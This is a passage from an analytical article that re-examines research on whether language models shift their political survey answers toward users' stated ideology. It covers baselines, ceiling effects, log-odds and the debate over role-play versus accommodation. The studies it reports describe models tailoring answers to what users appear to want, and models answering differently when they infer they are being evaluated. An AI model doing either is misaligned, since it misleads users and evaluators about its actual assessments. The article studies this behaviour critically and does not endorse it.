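Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift but argue that it can't explain all of it. One reason is a follow-up in which models usually predicted that even an unidentified user would want the answer Democrats prefer. Another is that models that leaned further left by default moved further right, whereas the researchers would expect a committed model to resist an instruction. This last argument is weak, because if every model followed the instruction and ended up at the same conservative position,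 those that started further left would also have moved further.

The think-tank cues are better evidence because a user who works at the Heritage Foundation and studies policy attitudes hasn't asked for a conservative answer. The models still gave more conservative answers, but the shift was smaller than when users declared their own politics. Part of that larger shift may have come from models playing a role, but the difference could equally arise because a researcher's employer is a weaker sign of their politics than their own declaration.

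Another limitation is that the models had to answer with a single letter. Törnberg and Schimmel's shifts therefore show which option a model picks when it has to pick one, and many users may never get such an answer. Timoneda objects that studies of this type count a refusal only when the model openly declines to answer, which rarely happens on a questionnaire. In his own conversations about abortion, he let models reply freely and also counted as refusals any answers that described both sides without endorsing either. By that standard, GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time, and the other five systems refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time.

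The researchers note that the party labels and benchmarks are specific to the United States and that the benchmarks date from 2017 to 2021. If party opinion has moved since then, each model's distance from Democrats and Republicans would be somewhat different today, though this should affect the comparison between users less. They add that other wordings of the cues might change the size of the shifts and that future training methods might reduce them. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude more broadly that a test with a single prompt measures how a model responds to the user it infers, so audits should vary the user's identity and report how much the answers change.

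### Newer models measured from a different baseline

Later results from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point the other way. Their sample includes two models released after April 2026, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The 2,700 invented biographies described the user as liberal, conservative or ideologically neutral, and the researchers paired them with 116 usable survey questions. A regression then estimated how far a liberal or conservative label moved the answers on a five-point scale, compared with the neutral label:

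| Model | Shift for conservative user | Shift for liberal user | Shift asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.24 | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.63 | 0.52 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.57 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.61 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.60 | 0.87 | −0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 0.51 | −0.34 |

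Six of the eight models moved further for liberals than for conservatives, and the newest two moved about three times as far for liberals as for conservatives. The average shift was 0.63 points for liberals and 0.41 for conservatives. The DeepSeek and Llama models moved slightly further for conservatives.

The models, questions, cues and measure here all differ from those of Törnberg and Schimmel, so this isn't a replication. The difference in baseline may matter most. Törnberg and Schimmel measured shifts from the answers a model gave when it knew nothing about the user, but the figures in this table start from the answers given to a user who claims to be ideologically neutral. That user might seem to want a middle option, such as keeping spending the same or neither favoring nor opposing a policy. If a model that leans left by default chooses the middle option, its baseline moves right,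 farther from its answer to a liberal and closer to its answer to a conservative.

A small error in the baseline would be enough to produce the reversal. The average shift asymmetry in the table is −0.23, and a baseline error changes the asymmetry by twice its own size. If the neutral label moved the answers 0.11 or 0.12 points to the right of the true default, the asymmetry measured from that default would be about zero. Two of the nonpartisan personas that Törnberg and Schimmel tried, an "ordinary American" and a retiree, moved answers to the 30 most partisan questions by the equivalent of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

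The studies' results are closer for the total distance between the answers given to the two users, which doesn't depend on any baseline. Dividing the five-point results by 4, the length of the scale, puts them on a range from 0 to 1. The answers given to the liberal and the conservative are then 0.15 apart for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.17 apart for GPT-6 Luna, compared with an average of 0.16 in Törnberg and Schimmel's first run. The match is only rough, because the two scales measure movement differently and the open models in the newer study showed larger gaps, from 0.21 to 0.37.

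Missing answers complicate the newer results too. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no usable answer to 17.9 percent of the biography prompts on the first attempt, and the researchers resubmitted such prompts up to five more times. They dropped Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this part of the study because only 59 percent of its answers were usable even after retries, and missing answers were more common when the user was conservative. For the models in the table, the effect of ideology persisted when the researchers compared only cases that a model had answered for every type of user. Missing answers are therefore unlikely to explain why most of these models moved further for liberals, but the choice of baseline still could.

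## Limited room to move on one side

By default, the six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment gave the answer closer to Democrats on about three quarters of the 500 partisan questions. A progressive user could therefore raise that share by at most about 25 percentage points, while a conservative user could lower it by up to about 75. This is a ceiling effect, where starting near the end of a scale limits how much movement can be measured. It can make a model look as if it favors conservatives even when it responds equally strongly to both users.

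### How much a hard limit could explain

The study gives the shares as ranges across the six models. At the midpoints of those ranges, which are rough averages, the models were closer to Democrats on 73.5 percent of questions by default, 89 percent for the progressive user and 28.5 percent for the conservative one. The share rose by 15.5 points for the progressive user and fell by 45 points for the conservative one, so the fall was 29.5 points larger.

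Suppose that both cues are strong enough to move the share by 45 points. With the progressive cue, the share could rise only 26.5 points before reaching the limit of 100 percent, so the two shifts would differ by 18.5 points. The limit could therefore account for a little over 60 percent of the observed difference. It couldn't account for the rest, because the share rose only to 89 percent, 11 points below the limit.

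The distance measure has a limit of its own, since even the closest single answer in the earlier gun example was 0.1 away from Democrats. The supplement to the study lists each model's average distance from Democrats on the 30 most partisan questions. The last column is for a user who claims to be "an ordinary American answering a survey":

| Model | Default | Progressive user | Conservative user | Ordinary American |
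|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.189 | 0.804 | 0.272 |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.188 | 0.645 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.816 | 0.315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.222 | 0.653 | 0.307 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.168 | 0.748 | 0.225 |

No model's average distance was below 0.168 for any user. GPT-5 started 0.172 from Democrats, so it had almost no room to move closer if 0.168 is treated as the limit, and it did not move closer for the progressive user. The four models that started furthest from Democrats all moved at least 0.085 closer for that user.

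Models' answers can also stop shifting before they reach the end of a scale. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven commercial models 70 questions like those of the Political Compass. They instructed each model to adopt political personas ranging from moderate to radical, rather than describing a user to it. On the economic scale, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers as the radical left persona than as the intermediate one. A shift to neutral answers doesn't explain this, because they made up only 1.9 percent of the total under the radical persona, compared with 37.9 percent by default. The researchers don't know whether the models' training, the prompts or the questionnaire caused the reversal.

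### Closing the same fraction of the gap

As the earlier example of proportional accommodation showed, a model can also produce unequal shifts without reaching any limit. Place the left-leaning user at −a and the right-leaning user at +a, and call the default d. If the model closes the same fraction w of the gap for every user, its answer to a user at u is:

answer = (1 − w)d + wu

The answer is a weighted average of the model's own position and the user's. Subtracting the default from the answer to the right-leaning user gives the rightward shift, and subtracting the answer to the left-leaning user from the default gives the leftward shift:

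rightward shift = w(a − d)

leftward shift = w(a + d)

ratio = (a − d)/(a + d)

The fraction w cancels, so the ratio depends only on where the default lies between the two users. For a default left of center, it grows quickly as the default approaches the left-leaning user:

| Default's distance from the center, as a fraction of the left-leaning user's | Rightward shift ÷ leftward shift |
|---|---|
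| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 7/9 | 8 |
| 6/7 | 13 |

This even-handed rule therefore produces a ratio of 8 to 1 when d = −7a/9, so the ratio alone can't show that a model treats conservatives differently.

Whether the models' defaults lie that far to one side depends on where the models place the users, which nobody has measured. GPT-5, for example, averaged −1.07 on a scale from −2 to +2 when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the Political Compass Test for their main experiment. The rule predicts a ratio of 3.3 if GPT-5 places the two users at the ends of that scale, and 7.5 if it places them at −1.4 and +1.4.

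The shares allow a better test because their end points have clear meanings. A model that always sided with Democrats would score 100 percent, and one that always sided with Republicans would score 0. Starting from 73.5 percent, the rough average model closed 58 percent of the gap to 100 (15.5 out of 26.5 points) and 61 percent of the gap to 0 (45 out of 73.5 points). A simple behavior would produce these nearly equal fractions if the model gave the answer of the user's party on about 60 percent of questions and kept its default on the rest.

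This match comes from midpoints rather than from individual models, and the result is less clear for distances. If the users' views lie at the lowest and highest averages in the table, 0.168 and 0.816, the models closed 77 percent of the gap to the left and 84 percent of the gap to the right on the 30 most partisan questions. If the users' views lie at 0 and 1 instead, the models closed 27 and 63 percent. The first pair of end points makes the rule look better than it is because it comes from the models' own answers. The second makes the rule look worse because no single answer can be at a distance of 0 from a divided party.

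Other data partly fit the rule and partly contradict it. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, the models moved 52.0 points under the most extreme economic-right persona and 37.8 under the economic-left one, on scales from 0 to 100. But they ended 11.5 points from the right-wing end of the scale and only 7.9 from the left-wing end. Dividing each movement by the movement plus the remaining distance shows that the models covered about 82 percent of the available distance on the right and 83 percent on the left. These percentages are approximate because the movement also includes changes on a second, social scale. The researchers conclude that models may appear easier to steer to the right only because of where they started.

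Limited room explains the results less well on the study's scale from authority to liberty. The models started near the middle, at about 56 out of 100, where higher scores mean more liberty. The authoritarian persona moved them down by 49.9 points, and the libertarian one moved them up by 29.3. If the models had moved the same share of the available distance in each direction, the downward shift would have been about 1.3 times the upward one (56 divided by 44), but it was 1.7 times as large. They moved 89 percent of the way to the authoritarian end and 67 percent of the way to the libertarian end. The authoritarian persona may have been worded more forcefully, and all of these personas were instructions to the model rather than facts about a user.

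*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used personas, reports a result that neither proportional accommodation nor a ceiling can explain. Right-authoritarian descriptions moved every openly available model tested in the intended direction, but left-libertarian ones moved some of the smaller models to the right on economic questions. A ceiling would have kept those models where they were, and proportional accommodation would have moved them slightly left.

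The clearest counterexample is Timoneda's result for GPT-5.5 on abortion. The model's default position was 6.79 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most liberal, and it shifted by nearly equal amounts, 1.61 points for liberals and 1.97 for conservatives. If the most liberal users wanted a 10 and the most conservative a 0, the model closed 50 percent of the gap for liberals but only 29 percent for conservatives. For users equally far from the center, the two percentages would match only if those users were almost 18 points from it, and the scale extends only 5 points either way. By the standard of proportional accommodation, GPT-5.5 therefore favored liberals.

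Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured shifts from the answers that models gave to a user labeled ideologically neutral. If a model treats that user as a person at 0, then under the rule it moves part of the way from its default d to the center and answers (1 − w)d. The shifts from this baseline are wa in both directions, whatever the default. Proportional accommodation would therefore produce no asymmetry in this experiment, though it would produce a large one in Törnberg and Schimmel's design. That would explain why the rightward excess disappeared, but not why six of the eight models moved further for liberals. Those models either responded more strongly to the liberal label or placed the neutral user to the right of center.

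### The same answers on different scales

Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the leftward change in shares is "compressed against the ceiling", but argue that the asymmetry isn't an artifact of the scale because it appears in the shares as well as in the distances. However, the asymmetry is much smaller in the shares, and converting them to log-odds shrinks it further.

The odds are the share divided by what remains, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Near 0 or 100 percent, a small change in the share can change the odds a lot. Going from 50 to 55 percent raises the odds only from 1 to 1.2, while going from 90 to 95 percent raises them from 9 to 19. In the rough average model, the odds of an answer closer to Democrats were 2.8 by default, 8.1 for the progressive user and 0.4 for the conservative one. The progressive cue multiplied the odds by 2.9, raising the log-odds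 by 1.07, and the conservative cue divided the odds by 7, lowering the log-odds by 1.94.

| Scale | Rightward shift | Leftward shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the user's own party | 0.081 | 0.010 | 8.0 |
| Share of questions, in percentage points | 45 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| Share of questions, in log-odds | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.8 |

The last two rows are illustrations because they use midpoints, but they show how much of the headline ratio depends on the unit. If both cues changed the log-odds by exactly 1.5, one would raise the share by 19 points and the other would lower it by 35. The ratio in percentage points would be 1.8, even though the two cues had equally strong effects.

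No scale is correct in every case. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Analysis of Paired Observations* advises checking whether changes depend on the level of the measurements and, if so, trying a logarithmic scale. Log-odds extend this idea to shares, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. But a conservative user who wants to know how many answers changed would learn more from percentage points.

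The models also differ in ways the midpoints don't show. Each model's share rose by 10 to 17 points for the progressive user and fell by 28 to 62 points for the conservative one. Given those limits and the ranges of the shares themselves, a single model's ratio in log-odds could be from about 1.0, which is even, to about 4.6.

The table of distances implies that, on the 30 most partisan questions, five of the models moved between 3.7 and 11.1 times as far for the conservative user as for the progressive one. GPT-5 has no meaningful ratio because its answers moved slightly away from Democrats for the progressive user. Treating each average distance as a proportion and converting it to log-odds reduces the other models' ratios to between 3.0 and 7.6. This correction is probably too small, because it assumes that a distance of 0 is possible. The asymmetry on these questions remains on the log-odds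 scale, but the lower limit on the distances could still explain part of it.

### Leaning further left and moving further right

Törnberg and Schimmel also compared the models with one another. Those that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative user (a correlation of +0.80) and less far left for the progressive user (−0.79). A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers argue that both results are evidence against a fixed ideology, because they would expect one to make the most left-leaning models resist a conservative user.

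The correlations count against that kind of resistance, but proportional accommodation also predicts them. If every model closes the same fraction of the gap and places the users at the same points, the rightward shift w(a − d) grows linearly as d moves left, and the leftward shift w(a + d) shrinks linearly. The correlations would then be exactly +1 and −1, yet each model's own position would still have a weight of 1 − w in every answer. The researchers write that a ceiling-and-floor account predicts both correlations.

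Some of the correlation also arises because the same default answers are used to measure how far left a model leans and how far it moved. Any error in the default therefore distorts both numbers. Statisticians call this overlap mathematical coupling. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) give an example from medicine in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial readings improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better in those patients. The relationship disappeared under more suitable analysis.

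Coupling can produce a strong correlation even between unrelated numbers. Let x be the first measurement and y the second, with the same variance σ² and no relationship between them. The covariance of x with the change y − x is −σ², and the variance of the change is 2σ². The correlation is therefore:

−σ²/(σ × √2σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

If lean is scored so that larger numbers mean further left, the correlation between the models' default lean and their rightward shift is positive. The reported correlation of +0.80 is only slightly above the 0.71 that would arise if the models' default answers were uncorrelated with their answers to a conservative.

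A related problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. For example, on the 30 most partisan questions, GPT-5 was by default the closest of the six models to Democrats, at a distance of 0.172. When the user was an ordinary American, its distance was 0.315, and only Claude was further away. Measured from 0.315, GPT-5's rightward shift falls from 0.644 to 0.501. Random variation between repeated answers was small in this study, so the wording of the prompt probably matters more here than chance.

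One remedy is to measure the default twice, using one measurement for the lean and the other for the shift. The supplement allows this because the researchers also tried three users without obvious politics. Across the 30 questions, the correlation between the default lean and the rightward shift is 0.83 when both use the same default measurement. It is 0.76 when the lean is measured from the answers given to a student doing civics homework, 0.24 with an ordinary American, and 0.08 with a retiree. Chiolero and colleagues warn that this method pushes the correlation toward zero when the second measurement is noisy, so the low values don't prove that there is no relationship. But a correlation that depends this much on the choice of a supposedly neutral user is weak evidence about the models' ideology.

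The statistician Oldham proposed another remedy in 1962, which is to compare the change with the average of the first and second measurements instead of with the first alone. The covariance then becomes:

cov((x + y)/2, y − x) = (variance of y − variance of x)/2

The result is zero whenever the two sets of measurements are equally spread out, so coupling alone no longer creates a correlation. The sign of the result depends only on whether the models moved closer together or further apart.

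On the 30 questions, Oldham's method gives different results for the two users. For the progressive user, it changes the correlation between leaning left and shifting left only from −0.94 to −0.83, because the standard deviation of the models' distances fell from 0.053 to 0.019. The models converged, as they would near a ceiling or under proportional accommodation. For the conservative user, it changes the correlation from +0.83 to −0.41, because the standard deviation rose to 0.076. If all the models had closed the same fraction of the gap, they would have converged here too.

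The conservative cue also spread out the six models' shares on the 500 questions, from within 7 points of one another by default to a range of 29 points. The progressive cue left them within 8 points of one another, so the convergence on the left isn't clear in this larger set. Starting from the midpoint of 73.5 percent, the models closed between about 40 and 80 percent of the gap to the Republican end, so they evidently differ a great deal in how strongly they accommodate a conservative. The correlation of −0.41 therefore doesn't mean that left-leaning models moved less. As Chiolero and colleagues point out, large individual differences in change can increase the spread even when change is unrelated to the starting point.

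Stroke researchers have a similar dispute about the proportional recovery rule, which closely resembles proportional accommodation. It holds that most patients regain about 70 percent of the movement they could regain. *Recovery after stroke* criticizes the rule, arguing that correlations between initial impairment and recovery can be spurious even without measurement error if the scale has a ceiling and most patients improve. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) defend the rule in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, but accept that Oldham's method can't rule out a ceiling. A treatment that helps everyone equally also reduces the spread of scores if some patients reach the top of the scale. The language models' convergence for the progressive user is ambiguous in the same way.

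Six models are too few to choose between these explanations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of +0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, and the interval for −0.79 runs from −0.98 to 0.06. Both intervals include zero and the value that coupling alone would produce. Removing GPT-5 alone also lowers the correlation on the 30 questions from 0.83 to 0.60.

Goldsmith and colleagues recommend comparing rules by how well they predict held-out data. For language models, one could fit proportional accommodation and a constant shift with a ceiling to the answers to some questions, then see which rule better predicts the answers to the rest.

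## Whom the model takes the user to be when no one is named

Every shift starts from a model's default answers, which the previous calculations treated as the model's own position. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that these answers are partly a response to an imagined user. On this account, a model that sees only a multiple-choice question about gun laws still infers that the person asking is probably someone who would prefer a left-leaning answer. Part of the default lean would then come from matching the imagined user's opinions.

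The idea is plausible because models can adjust to political views that users never state. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), for example, ChatGPT inferred the politics of personas whose orientation was not stated and tailored its answers accordingly.

Proportional accommodation shows what an imagined user would do to the measurements. Under that rule, a model with its own position d answers a user at u with (1 − w)d + wu. If it places an unnamed user at g, its default becomes:

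N = (1 − w)d + wg

For named users at −a and +a, the shifts from this default are:

rightward shift = w(a − g)

leftward shift = w(a + g)

The model's own position cancels out, so the asymmetry depends only on where the model places the unnamed user. Suppose a model's own position is at the center, it weights its own position and the user's equally, and it places an unnamed user at −0.6. Its default answer is then −0.3. It answers −0.5 to a progressive at −1 and +0.5 to a conservative at +1, so it moves 0.2 to the left and 0.8 to the right. An auditor would find a left-leaning default and a shift four times as large for the conservative, although the model has no lean of its own and gives both users' positions the same weight. For a ratio of 8, it would have to place the unnamed user at about −0.78, most of the way to the progressive's position.

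### Predicting the answer the asker wants

Törnberg and Schimmel questioned the models about this imagined user. They took the 30 most partisan Pew questions and, instead of telling the model to reply with a single letter, asked which option the person asking wanted to hear and why, and then asked for the model's own answer. Each of the six models answered every question twice under each of the main experiment's six conditions. Of the 2,160 replies, 2,038 contained letters for both answers. They defined the Democratic option as the one whose popularity among Democrats most exceeded its popularity among Republicans, and the Republican option as the reverse.

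When the prompt revealed nothing about the user, the models predicted that the user wanted the Democratic option 75 percent of the time and the Republican option 11 percent of the time. The Democratic figure ranged from 60 to 93 percent across models. It averaged 87 percent for the progressive Democrat and 19 percent for the conservative Republican, so the figure for the unnamed user was 12 points below the progressive's and 56 points above the conservative's. If these percentages represented the users' positions in the formula, the rightward shift would be 4.7 times the leftward one.

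One objection is that a model may report its own answer as the one the user wants. People make a similar mistake, called the false consensus effect, when they overestimate how many others share their choices. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, found this effect in four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave each model four everyday dilemmas, assigned it a choice in each, and asked what percentage of the public would agree. In three of the four dilemmas, each model's estimates depended on the choice it had been assigned. The estimates were about the general public, not the user, so they make the objection plausible but don't prove it.

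The models' own answers in the main experiment fit the objection too. The predicted rates of 75, 87 and 19 percent fall within the ranges of the six models' Democratic-leaning shares under the same three conditions, although the two sets of figures cover different questions and use different definitions. We would expect this match whether models adapt their answers to what they think the user wants or infer what the user wants from their own answers. GPT-4o's results also fit both explanations. It still predicted the Democratic option fairly often for the conservative user, and its own answers moved least for that user in the main experiment.

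Replies in which a model's prediction differed from its own answer would be the most informative. Törnberg and Schimmel recorded both letters but don't report how often they differed. They respond to doubts about self-reports by saying that the predictions show how models read the prompt, not what computation produces the answers. That limit is reasonable, but it weakens their argument that the default lean is partly opinion-matching, because that is a claim about what produces the answers and these predictions can't establish it.

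### A researcher near the political center

In another follow-up, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 usable descriptions, 94 percent mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91 percent cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. This fits the main experiment, in which an introduction from a university auditor changed each model's share of Democratic-leaning answers by at most 5 points. If a model already assumes that a researcher is asking, the introduction adds little. (It would also add little if the model assumed nothing and saw no political meaning in the job.)

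However, the models placed this imagined person almost exactly in the political center, with an average rating of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If the named users are at the ends of that scale, the formula gives a ratio of 3.1 to 2.9, or about 1.07, whereas the predicted answers implied a ratio of 4.7.

The two follow-ups support the conclusion that the models take the user to be a researcher, but not that they take this researcher to be left-leaning. The rating of 3.9 is the most direct evidence of how the models place the researcher politically, and it shows hardly any lean. Törnberg and Schimmel write that the follow-ups converge, since 3.9 is slightly left of center, and add that public debate often portrays researchers as left-leaning.

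Several explanations could reconcile these results. Models may avoid attributing politics to a stranger and choose the midpoint by default, in which case the rating is weak evidence of whom they take the user to be. The average could come from mostly 4s or from liberal and conservative ratings that canceled out. A centrist might also want the Democratic option on many of these questions. For example, an option chosen by 85 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans has a large partisan gap, but it may be the most popular answer overall.

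A third explanation is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will view favorably. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that models can infer from a series of personality questions that they are being evaluated. GPT-4's answers changed by 1.20 human standard deviations. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found particularly strong effects in models trained to follow instructions and on topics such as gender and race, which also divide the American parties. A model could therefore take the user to be a centrist researcher and still give a left-leaning answer because it associates that answer with approval. Its default would depend on the test situation, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue, without matching the asker's politics.

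### Moving the zero point

The answers that Törnberg and Schimmel collected for their three civilian personas (the ordinary American, the civics student and the retiree) can replace the default as the zero point. In the table, positive positions are further from Democrats than the default is, and all figures are average distances on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Zero point | Position relative to default | Rightward shift | Leftward shift | Ratio | Shift asymmetry |
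|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | −0.008 | 0.477 | 0.059 | 8.1 | 0.418 |
| Default | 0 | 0.469 | 0.067 | 7.0 | 0.402 |
| Retiree | +0.032 | 0.437 | 0.099 | 4.4 | 0.338 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 | 0.434 | 0.102 | 4.3 | 0.332 |

The answers to the progressive and conservative users are the same in every row. Switching to the ordinary American reduces the ratio from 7.0 to 4.3 but reduces the difference between the shifts by only 17 percent.

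For the two shifts to be equal, the zero point would have to lie 0.201 to the right of the default, almost six times as far from it as the ordinary American is. If the ordinary American is close to neutral, an imagined left-leaning asker explains only a small part of the asymmetry on these questions. It could explain more if the models also imagine the ordinary American as left-leaning, which the data can't rule out.

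The average of +0.035 comes almost entirely from two models. GPT-5's answers to the ordinary American were 0.143 further from Democrats than its default answers, and Claude's were 0.066 further. The shifts in the other four models ranged from −0.025 to +0.020 and averaged about zero.

For GPT-5, the conclusion depends on the baseline. Its answers to the progressive user were 0.014 further from Democrats than its default answers, but 0.129 closer than its answers to the ordinary American. GPT-5's answers to all three civilian personas were also to the right of its default, which makes it the best candidate in this sample for a model that imagines a left-leaning user by default. But the comparison covers only 30 questions, and Törnberg and Schimmel describe it as exploratory.

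They offer two explanations for the personas' positions. An "ordinary American" and a retiree may suggest Middle America and older voters, while a civics student suggests someone young. Alternatively, the default may lie slightly left of a truly nonpartisan user. They don't try to decide between these explanations.

Törnberg and Schimmel concede that no prompt is free of social cues, but they reply that the personas differ from the default far less than the conservative user does.

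That reply is convincing for the rightward shift of 0.469, which is more than 13 times the largest persona difference, but less so for the leftward shift of 0.067, which is only about twice that difference. The reply also undermines the stronger claim that the default is not neutral. Without a neutral reference point, the data can show that the default is left of an "ordinary American", but not that it is left of neutral.

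Survey respondents also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking, which researchers call interviewer effects. Comparing interviewers shows how much the answers change, but not which interviewer, if any, got the respondent's real opinion. Likewise, how much more a model shifts for one side than the other is always measured against a particular baseline user, which is a reason to use more than one.

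### A fact about the user or an instruction

The rightward shift is large from any of these baselines, but models may still be treating the party label as an instruction to answer in that party's voice. If so, the asymmetry would show that a conservative voice is further from the model's default than a progressive one, not that the model defers more to conservatives.

A model that treated the label as a request for a conservative answer would also predict that the user wanted one. The predicted answers that Törnberg and Schimmel cite against this explanation therefore don't rule it out, and the drop from 75 to 19 percent is compatible with both explanations.

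*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) more directly compares prompts that describe the user with prompts that assign the model a role. It tested GPT-3.5 on 418 statements from a German voting-advice tool. Each prompt began with either "I am" or "You are", followed by the name and details of one of six parliamentary party leaders. The model's agreement with the leader's party rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points when the user claimed to be the leader and 8.6 points when the model was told to play the leader.

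Batzner and colleagues expected the role to replace the model's usual position, but it only partly did. They suggest calling both changes personalization rather than sycophancy. Because the effects were equal, we can't tell from the size of a shift which process caused it, but this doesn't prove that the model treated the user's introduction as an instruction.

Newer models don't all behave this way. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave three models a questionnaire on environmental attitudes and six professional roles, such as chief financial officer. They measured the average distance from each model's default on two scales from 0 to 10:

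| Model | Model plays the role | User has the role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

GPT-5.2's answers shifted much less when the role was given to the user than when it was given to the model, so it evidently did not treat the two prompts as equivalent. Claude's answers shifted slightly more for the user's role than for its own. The roles were occupations, though, and a model may respond differently to party labels.

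Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) avoided the ambiguous "As a" in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on a short news item, described the user's political group in a separate block of background information, and told the models not to mention the group. Every model's comments still shifted significantly toward the position associated with that group. This is good evidence that the shift doesn't require an apparent request to speak as a conservative or a progressive. But the prompt described the task as an analysis for a user with this background, which a model could interpret as a request to tailor the comment.

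Some of the comments may also have resembled role-play. Six of the 13 models moved less far right for the most conservative group, the Faith and Flag Conservatives, than for the Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues read the affected comments and found that the models had switched from speaking as the persona to analyzing the Faith and Flag group with detachment. They did not see this switch for the Committed Conservatives, which suggests that models sometimes adopt a user's voice even when the prompt presents the user's politics as background.

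In a further test, Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five of the models and varied the user's politics and opinions separately. If the models treated a description of the user only as an instruction to play a role, giving them an explicit role should have largely overridden it. The assigned persona changed the models' starting answers but explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far information about the user moved those answers. This favors the explanation that the models accommodate the user, although a model might also blend two instructions.

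*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found similar evidence in another kind of task. All seven models were more sycophantic, by an average of 13.6 percent, when users stated a belief as their own than when the same belief was attributed to someone else. Models therefore respond to who holds a belief as well as to its presence in the prompt.

Nobody has measured how much of the party-label results comes from models accommodating the user and how much from models reading the label as an instruction to play a role. Role-play could exaggerate the asymmetry, because a model that leans left by default would change its answers less to play a progressive than to play a conservative.

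## The same position argued by left-leaning and right-leaning users

A party label at the start of a prompt can look like a request to speak for that party. To avoid this, Elbouanani and colleagues left out the label and had simulated users argue with a model for five turns, revealing their politics only through the reasons they gave. This let the researchers have users of different political orientations defend the same position and compare how often the model accepted it.

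The experiment used four openly available models: Llama-3-70B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba. Each model gave its view of a proposition before seeing any message from the user. A panel of language models judged whether each reply during the conversation challenged, qualified or adopted the user's argument.

### Old debates and scripted users

The researchers took real arguments from Debate.org, where two people argued opposite sides of a question and readers voted on the winner. They rebuilt 5,376 debates as 7,075 conversations in which a model replaced one debater. They kept the remaining debater's first message as written and changed later ones only enough to address the model. They sorted the debaters into five groups, from Radical Left to Radical Right, based on their declared ideologies and their answers to 48 policy questions.

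By the fifth turn, the models adopted the arguments of 37.3 percent of Radical Left users, 39.0 percent of Left users, 28.1 percent of Center users, 15.5 percent of Right users and 3.3 percent of Radical Right users. Only 362 of the 7,075 conversations lasted five turns. Radical Right users made up 2.7 percent of the sample, so if they were as likely as other users to reach the fifth turn, their figure is based on about ten people's arguments, each replayed with several combinations of models.

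A regression that used the last reply of every conversation, however short, gives a more reliable estimate. It adjusts for how far the model's initial view was from the user's, how knowledgeable the user sounded and what style of argument the user chose. After these adjustments, the models were 7.6 percentage points more likely to adopt a Left user's argument than a Right user's. But the regression can't correct for everything that differed between the debaters, who chose their own topics, sides and arguments.

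The researchers therefore also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated users about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. In Persona mode, a language model playing the user received a political profile and argued the side that fit it. A Left user would usually defend the progressive position, which the model being tested often already held.

In argument mode, users with different political profiles defend the same position. For every proposition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three arguments in favor and three against from the standpoint of each of the five orientations, for a total of 1,860 arguments. The simulated user received the three arguments for one side and had to defend that side using only those arguments. For example, one proposition holds that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits to its shareholders. A Radical Left user could oppose it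 because companies exploit workers, while a Radical Right user could do so because national industry and sovereignty matter more than profit.

| Setting | Who chose the position | Adjusted Left–Right gap in adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | The original debater | 7.6 points | 6.1 to 9.2 |
| Persona mode | The simulated user | 36.5 points | 33.0 to 40.0 |
| Argument mode | The researchers, who assigned both sides | 13.6 points | 11.6 to 15.7 |

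The Debate.org gap is the smallest partly because the models rejected most of those arguments. By the last reply, the models had adopted about 21 percent of them, compared with 48 percent in Argument mode and 55 percent in Persona mode. The original debaters were writing to another person, while the simulated users had instructions to keep pressing the model.

In Argument mode, sounding like an expert instead of a casual commenter raised adoption by 9.1 points, less than the Left–Right gap. Adoption was 2.6 points higher for Radical Left users than for Center users but 22.0 points lower for Radical Right users, so the gap isn't just a penalty for extreme views.

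### Why the gap shrinks when everyone defends both sides

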